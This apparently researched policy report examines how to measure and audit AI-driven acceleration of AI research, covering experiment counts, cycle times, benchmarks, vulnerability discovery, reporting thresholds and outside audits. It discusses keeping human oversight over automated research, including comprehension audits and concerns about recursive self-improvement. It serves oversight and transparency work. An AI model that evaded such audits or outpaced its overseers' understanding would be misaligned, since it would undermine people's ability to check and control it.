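In AI research, predictive validity corresponds to how well results from small models predict results from large ones. Magnusson and colleagues found that small models ranked pairs of datasets with 80% accuracy. If the results follow normal distributions, that accuracy implies a correlation of about 0.81, and 75% accuracy would imply about 0.71. A laboratory whose small tests fell from 80% to 75% accuracy would therefore lose about 0.1 in correlation, and it would probably not notice unless it regularly compared small tests with large ones.

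The trade-off may be milder in AI research than in drug discovery. Scannell and Bosley expect different numbers where good candidates are common, and useful changes to a training recipe are probably much more common than useful drugs. AI developers can also test an idea on a larger model within days or weeks, which gives them more chances to catch a misleading small test. These advantages shrink if the idea matters only in the largest training runs.

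### Agents and experts on research tasks

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning tasks, such as speeding up a GPU kernel (a small program that runs on a GPU) and fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions. Agents and experts had the same starting code and hardware, and could check their scores as they worked. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. The agents used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now obsolete.

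The agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but this helped them only on short tasks.

| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | the best agents scored 4 times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents |
| 32 hours | the experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The 32 hours were spread over separate attempts, and only the best attempt counted. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, meaning they were no better than the starting code. Submitting many solutions gave agents more chances to succeed, but the experts made better use of additional time.

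The kernel task was an exception. Agents using each of the two models produced kernels that ran faster than any the nine experts on that task wrote. The task suited rapid trial and error unusually well, because an agent can run a kernel and immediately see whether it is correct and how long it takes.

There seems to be no direct update of the comparison. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a survey from September 2026, found no later results for this test or several similar ones from 2024 and 2025. On other benchmarks, newer agents do much better:

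- *Singularity-Bench* (2026) has six AI engineering tasks in which agents build complete systems. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 matched or beat systems built by people on all six and scored 1.25 on the benchmark's overall index. The other ten agents averaged 0.60, and six of the eleven scored zero on a task about running models efficiently.
- *Pro² Agent* (2026) describes an agent that won medals in 76% of 75 machine-learning competitions with a budget of 48 hours, more than with a shorter budget. This suggests that agents can now benefit from longer budgets. The figures come from the agent's own developers, who ran it only once with each budget.

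These tests still give the agents a score to improve, which makes them easier than most research. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents without such a score produced two papers that experts rejected. Wijk and colleagues also caution that their tasks were smaller than real research projects, with clearer goals and faster feedback. *RE-Bench* is therefore better evidence about narrow optimisation work at an AI company than about how the company chooses research directions.

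### Discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and security

In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a note from August 2026, METR searched public records for signs that AI was speeding up discovery across whole fields, with January 2026 as a possible turning point. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that errors probably remain even though its staff checked the results.

In mathematics, activity has risen. Researchers posted 377 new papers on combinatorics to a public archive in January 2026 and 743 in July. Mathematicians used AI to resolve three problems, or parts of problems, from well-known lists. One was the Jacobian conjecture, to which a mathematician and Claude Fable found a counterexample. METR considers these three results weak evidence of acceleration, because people solve problems on these lists so rarely that a few results can change the rate a lot.

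The rate of solutions rose more clearly for a longer list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the dates of many solutions are unreliable, and the rate had already risen in 2024 for unknown reasons. Papers are easier to count, but the count is a poor measure of their importance.

METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, where progress can be measured objectively. It examined seven long-running series, including the NanoGPT speedrun, the chess program Stockfish, file compression and software for planning problems. Stockfish kept improving at about its usual pace, and only one of its many changes, which made the program 0.6% faster, was credited to a language model. AI systems set some records in NanoGPT and in a similar contest for image recognition, but these gains were not unusually large.

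AI systems can find individual optimisations, but each may affect only a small part of the whole. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made a kernel 23% faster, which reduced the training time of its Gemini model by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

The optimisation series resemble AI research more closely than the mathematics lists do, and NanoGPT is a small version of AI research. But the series may not reflect progress inside AI companies, which have far more compute and can keep discoveries secret. METR also points out that people may have spent less on AI for these problems than for others.

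Discoveries have accelerated most clearly in the search for security flaws. The table shows the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in software from four organisations or projects. cURL transfers data over the internet, and OpenSSL encrypts it.

| | All of 2025 | 2026 | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 | 24 June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August |
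| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August |

AI clearly accounts for part of this. It is credited in the records with finding 15 of the 36 flaws in cURL and at least 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL. It is credited with only 11% of the flaws for Firefox and 1.3% for Microsoft, either because people found most of them without AI or because those who used AI didn't mention it.

In cURL, the number of flaws rated above "low" rose from 2 to 14, so the additional discoveries are not all trivial. Across the data sources, however, the number of severe flaws generally increased less than the number of minor ones.

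The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more new software vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. The extra discoveries may still have been important, since a flaw that developers fix before anyone exploits it is a success. Attacks can also come months or years after a flaw is discovered.

AI is well suited to finding security flaws because an agent can often prove that a flaw is real by writing a program that exploits it. According to Anthropic, engineers without security training have asked Mythos Preview to find flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. More attempts can produce more real discoveries without a matching increase in human checking, though people still have to fix the flaws. Bing's product tests and Stockfish's test games also give direct evidence of whether a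 change helps, and in both cases more testing appears to have brought more progress.

METR's data don't include the number or cost of searches, so they can't show whether each search became more productive. Part of the increase may come from greater spending. For example, Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free model use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

The closest parallels at an AI company are finding bugs in training code and speeding up kernels, where a quick test can usually confirm that a change works. Faster iteration should bring real gains in this work. It is less certain to help with new architectures or training methods, because small tests are a less reliable guide to whether they work.

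## What a checkable report would contain

A developer's reported experiments per researcher can double even if it learns no faster and nobody there means to mislead. This could happen as soon as a new tracking tool starts logging every trial by an agent as an experiment. The table lists five practices that inflate the measures, deliberately or out of habit, and the figure that would reveal each one.

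| Practice | What it improves | Figure that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting one experiment into several | experiment count | total number of runs |
| Favouring small, safe tests | experiment count, cycle time, validated yield | counts by size band and average gain per validated result |
| Leaving slow projects out of the sample | cycle time | number and age of ideas still open |
| Narrowing the definition of "active experimenter" | experiments per person | total experiments and total research staff |
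| Loosening validation | validated yield, cycle time | share of accepted results that pass a re-test under the old check |

Splitting experiments and running smaller ones both lower the average compute per experiment, so a reader who knows only the total compute can't tell which happened. A laboratory that relabels 100 sweeps of ten runs each as 1,000 single-run experiments still has the same 1,000 runs, at the same sizes. If its researchers had switched to smaller tests instead, the runs would have moved into lower size bands.

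Safe tests are harder to spot because they raise the validated yield. If a team's yield rises from 5% to 20% while its average gain falls from 2% to 0.3%, 100 experiments produce total gains of about 6% instead of 10%. The developer therefore has to report the size of its gains as well as their number.

Simple bookkeeping can reveal missing projects:

$$\text{open at start} + \text{started} - \text{finished} = \text{open at end}.$$

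A laboratory that begins a quarter with 300 open ideas, starts 500 and validates or drops 450 should have 350 left. If it reports 250, then 100 ideas are missing from its records. The totals would still match if a team closed a slow idea and reopened it under a new name, but someone reading the log might notice the change.

To detect looser validation, the developer can re-test a random sample of accepted results every quarter. If 42 out of 50 passed the original check in one quarter and 30 out of 50 in the next, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance.

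Companies may also want their numbers to look low. Chan and colleagues warn that a developer afraid of government intervention could understate how much of its research it has automated. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of an August 2026 Anthropic risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration under way. This doesn't show that Anthropic intended to understate it. Most of the practices in the table can also be reversed to lower the numbers. For example, a company could merge several experiments into one, and the change would again be visible in the number of runs.

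Measuring people's work doesn't always lead them to game the measure. The software company that told its engineers to double their pull requests found little sign that they were splitting up their work to meet the target. But the engineers' output was easier to inspect than a secret experiment log.

### A minimal report

A developer could publish the following once a quarter:

- **Experiments.** The number completed in each size band, based on the compute of the largest run, and the total number of runs.
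- **Compute.** The GPU-hours available for experiments and the GPU-hours that experiments used.
- **Time.** The median and 90th-percentile cycle time, the mean number of days spent in the queue, running and in human work, and the number of ideas open at the start and end of the quarter.
- **Results.** The number of validated results, the check they passed, their average gain, and the validated yield. Null results go on a separate line.
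- **People and agents.** Everyone in the research organisation, the number who launched an experiment, total agent runtime, and the number of experiments that agents launched themselves.
- **Definitions.** A document published before the quarter begins. If the developer changes a definition, it reports the figures under both the old and new versions for a year.

As an example of how to read these figures together, suppose three laboratories with 200 researchers each announce that experiments per researcher doubled from 5 to 10 in a quarter. One bought chips, one switched to smaller experiments, and one sped up the human part of research. A small experiment uses 1,000 GPU-hours on average, a medium one 10,000 and a large one 100,000. A gain counts as validated only if it holds at larger scale.

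| | More chips | Smaller tests | Faster human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 1,000 → 2,000 | 1,000 → 2,000 | 1,000 → 2,000 |
| Small | 800 → 1,600 | 800 → 1,810 | 800 → 1,600 |
| Medium | 180 → 360 | 180 → 180 | 180 → 360 |
| Large | 20 → 40 | 20 → 10 | 20 → 40 |
| GPU-hours available (millions) | 5 → 10 | 5 → 5 | 10 → 10 |
| GPU-hours used (millions) | 4.6 → 9.2 | 4.6 → 4.6 | 4.6 → 9.2 |
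| Mean days in queue | 4 → 3 | 4 → 3 | 1 → 4 |
| Mean days running | 7 → 7 | 7 → 4 | 7 → 7 |
| Mean days of human work | 13 → 13 | 13 → 13 | 16 → 6 |
| Median cycle time (days) | 20 → 19 | 20 → 17 | 20 → 14 |
| 90th-percentile cycle time (days) | 45 → 44 | 45 → 41 | 45 → 33 |
| Validated results | 50 → 100 | 50 → 50 | 50 → 100 |
| Validated yield | 5% → 5% | 5% → 2.5% | 5% → 5% |

The laboratory that bought chips was already using 92% of its compute, so it couldn't have doubled its experiments at the same sizes without the new chips. The human work on each idea took as long as before. Agents may still have helped, because each researcher now handles about twice as many ideas at once, so the figures don't show that the chips alone were enough.

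The laboratory with smaller tests ran half as many large experiments as before, on almost exactly the same compute. Its cycle time fell, but it validated no more results. If it had validated 100, the switch would have been a real improvement, because its researchers would have learned to get good answers from less compute.

Only the laboratory where human work became faster has evidence that its researchers, with or without AI, needed less time for each idea. It was able to double the number of experiments it ran because more than half of its chips had been idle. It now uses 92% of them, the queue has grown from one day to four, and another doubling would require more chips or smaller experiments.

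All three laboratories could publish identical charts of experiments per researcher, and perhaps of agent use, so these figures alone would not distinguish them.

Real laboratories will usually show a mixture of these changes. A reader can separate some of them with an identity:

$$\text{experiments} = \frac{\text{compute available} \times \text{share used}}{\text{mean compute per experiment}}.$$

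Suppose available compute rises by 50%, the share in use rises from 80% to 90%, and the average experiment uses 16% less compute. The number of experiments then doubles, since 1.5 × 1.125 / 0.84 is about 2. On a logarithmic scale, the extra compute accounts for 58% of the increase, smaller experiments for 25% and higher utilization for 17%. This breakdown doesn't explain why utilization rose, so the reader also needs the times for each stage.

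Small changes in the number of validated results don't mean much, because the number varies by chance. If a laboratory validates about 50 results a quarter, the count will typically vary by around 7, so a rise to 60 isn't clear evidence of a change, but a rise to 100 is. Some ideas take longer than a quarter to validate, so the developer should update its yields for earlier quarters as results arrive.

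### What other proposals would add

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics that cover how much of AI research is automated, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work. Because their purpose is broader, the metrics don't include experiment counts or cycle time, but several would fill gaps in the minimal report.

| Metric | What it would add | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
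|---|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | whether validated results add up to better algorithms | moderate to high | low to moderate |
| Researcher time allocation | what people do during the human stages | moderate | low to moderate |
| Distribution of compute use | how much compute agents, customers and main training runs take from experiments | moderate to high | high |
| Defects in AI-generated work | how many errors get past the checks | low to moderate | moderate to high |

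The ratings are Chan and colleagues' own. Compute efficiency is the most important addition because it measures an outcome. Measuring it may require training extra models, and it doesn't measure how good the best model is. Reaching 50% on a benchmark could take much less compute while the highest score anyone can achieve stays at 75%.

To measure how researchers spend their time, Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. The software could show whether people have moved from writing code to prompting agents and reviewing their output. It would miss time spent thinking away from the computer, and it couldn't show whether an hour of reviewing is more tiring than an hour of coding.

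To measure defects, a company would examine random samples of pull requests, data analyses and logs of training runs. It would record how serious each defect was, whether a person had reviewed the work, and how long the defect went unnoticed. These records would be useful alongside validated yield, because a company could complete more experiments while more of its errors went undetected.

Cycle time would help with a weakness that Chan and colleagues acknowledge in their metrics. AI could automate nearly all research tasks but still depend on people for one, such as choosing research directions. Automating that last task might greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measured share of automated work. But if people had been slow at the task, the part of cycle time spent on human stages would fall sharply.

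CSET based its recommendations on a closed workshop in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. It divides indicators into broad AI capabilities, benchmarks for AI research tasks, and signs of what is happening inside companies. It rates measurements of research progress and researchers' qualitative impressions as especially valuable and especially feasible to collect now.

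One of CSET's suggestions is that companies compare the compute they use for experiments designed mainly by people with the compute they use for those designed mainly by AI. An experiment log could easily include this comparison, which would indicate how much managers trust agents' research taste. The definition of "designed mainly by" would also have to stay fixed, since many experiments will start with a person's idea and an agent's plan.

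CSET also cautions that better data may not settle how far automated research could go. People who expect progress to level off and people who expect it to accelerate make different assumptions about how research works, and may interpret the same data differently. If the number of validated results doubled, for example, those who expect acceleration could see the start of an explosion, while those who expect a plateau could conclude that these were the last of the easy gains.

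In September 2026, OpenAI argued that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. OpenAI repeated this in November and divided its own figures into the inputs to research, the research process, and the resulting improvements in models. Experiment counts and cycle times describe the research process, so a complete account would also include inputs and model improvements.

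OpenAI's September post doesn't list the figures a law should cover. The company promises to continue its disclosures without a law, while balancing them against the need to protect security and proprietary information. It could define "experiment" and "active experimenter" now with little risk to either.

### Thresholds and the law

Even if a developer published all these figures and they showed that its research had become three times as fast, this would not necessarily trigger any action. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had proposed levels at which its published research metrics would trigger limits. It also pointed out that nobody had established which values of Chan and colleagues' metrics would indicate too much risk.

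Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for AI research in their safety policies, but these concern what AI can do or how fast it improves. As Chan and colleagues describe them, Anthropic's threshold is reached when two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate happen in one year. OpenAI's "High" threshold applies to models whose help, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

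Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, said she thinks Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold in its policy, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate that progress has doubled doesn't settle the question, because its baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's is 2018 to 2024. Anthropic's promised analysis should cover where the company stands against the policy, according to Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat.

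A fixed limit on experiments per researcher would be a bad threshold. A laboratory could stay below it by merging experiments or hiring people who run none, while one that switched to many tiny tests might exceed it without increasing risk. *Comprehension Audits* cites a survey of 25 AI researchers in which some doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for automated research. One thought that more concrete lines would have less to do with the actual danger.

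Activity data could more sensibly trigger an investigation than a halt to research. For example, a developer could agree in advance to invite outside reviewers if the human part of its cycle time halved within a year while its experiments stayed the same size. A false alarm would take up some staff time but wouldn't stop any research.

No law in force appears to require AI developers to report experiment counts or cycle times. In January 2026 CSET found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 did little to make automated research more transparent. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but such descriptions aren't data about research speed. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, but CSET thinks the Act may not cover models that companies use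 only internally and outside the EU. OpenAI was still calling for mandatory reporting in November, which suggests that it knew of no such requirement.

Companies have little reason to collect these data carefully for outsiders, and some reason to release only figures that appeal to investors. But CSET warns that strict reporting laws could backfire. Companies that now talk informally to officials might let their lawyers decide what to share, and a law could lock in definitions that soon become obsolete. A law that required developers to publish and keep to their own definitions, without dictating every detail, would reduce the risk of obsolete definitions but make companies harder to compare.

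### Secrecy, privacy and paperwork

The most serious objection to the minimal report is that a competitor could use total compute and size bands to estimate how large a developer's research programme is and how productively it uses its chips. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive for this reason.

The developer could hide absolute levels by indexing every figure to 100 in a base quarter. Readers could still check whether experiments had grown faster than compute, but they couldn't tell how many chips the company had. Publishing the figures six months late would make them less useful to competitors, but also less useful as an early warning.

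Confidential reporting to governments, which Chan and colleagues favour for such figures, would protect companies better. But if governments published only industry totals, they could hide the most important changes. If five companies run the same number of experiments and one then doubles its number, the total rises by only 20%. Totals also offer little secrecy when few companies report. If only two do, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.

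CSET describes a two-tier system in which the government receives detailed data and the public receives a summary. The government could see each company's cycle times by stage and size band, while the public saw only the medians. American officials could start with voluntary agreements through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and CSET thinks existing powers such as the Defense Production Act could compel disclosure if necessary. CSET also recommends protecting whistleblowers, who could reveal that a company had quietly changed a definition.

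Staff privacy is easier to protect, because the minimal report needs dates for ideas rather than a record of what is on each person's screen. But managers could still use the log to rank researchers, who would then have a reason to avoid slow and difficult questions. Reporting only on groups of, say, 20 or more people would help, as would keeping individual cycle times out of performance reviews.

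Keeping these records would take little time. If logging a hypothesis and a decision takes three minutes per experiment, 2,000 experiments a quarter would take 100 hours, or half an hour for each of 200 researchers. Schedulers already record queue and run times, and Chan and colleagues suggest that software could classify jobs automatically. Re-testing would be a larger burden. Fifty re-tests averaging 10,000 GPU-hours each would use about 5% of the 9.2 million GPU-hours in the example.

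### Checking the figures from outside

An auditor can look up a random sample of the scheduler's jobs in the experiment log to find work that someone left out, and look up logged experiments in the scheduler to find any that nobody ran. If 5% of jobs have no matching experiment, a random sample of 60 jobs has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

The auditor also has to know that nobody has rewritten the log. Each quarter, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code computed from the file that would change with even a tiny edit. Publishing the hash would keep the log's contents secret but let an auditor confirm later that they hadn't changed. It wouldn't show that the entries were true when they were written.

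*Comprehension Audits* proposes that outside auditors also choose a piece of research, such as a completed experiment, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If those people didn't understand it well enough, they would have to pause that work and any release that depended on it. A complete experiment log would give the auditors a list to choose from. The audits wouldn't measure speed, but they could reveal that a laboratory was producing validated results faster than its staff could understand them.

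METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much access an auditor can get. According to the summary that thezvi quotes, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on agents. It also conducted about 15 interviews. The summary doesn't mention experiment counts or cycle times, but Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data, so METR may have seen them.

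Infobae reports that Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR attributed its higher figure of 1.9 to newer models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. An outsider with access only to public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

An audit can still leave the public with little to check. METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted it. METR was allowed to disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had removed material, and whether its conclusions depended on that material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It takes no payment from AI companies for its work, according to KSL, but they do give it access to their models.

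Before the auditor starts work, a future agreement could name the figures that the company may not redact. The totals in the minimal report would be good candidates because they don't reveal what the experiments were about. Thezvi, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, would go further and have Congress subpoena the full METR report. That would give lawmakers the evidence without publishing it, provided they kept it confidential.
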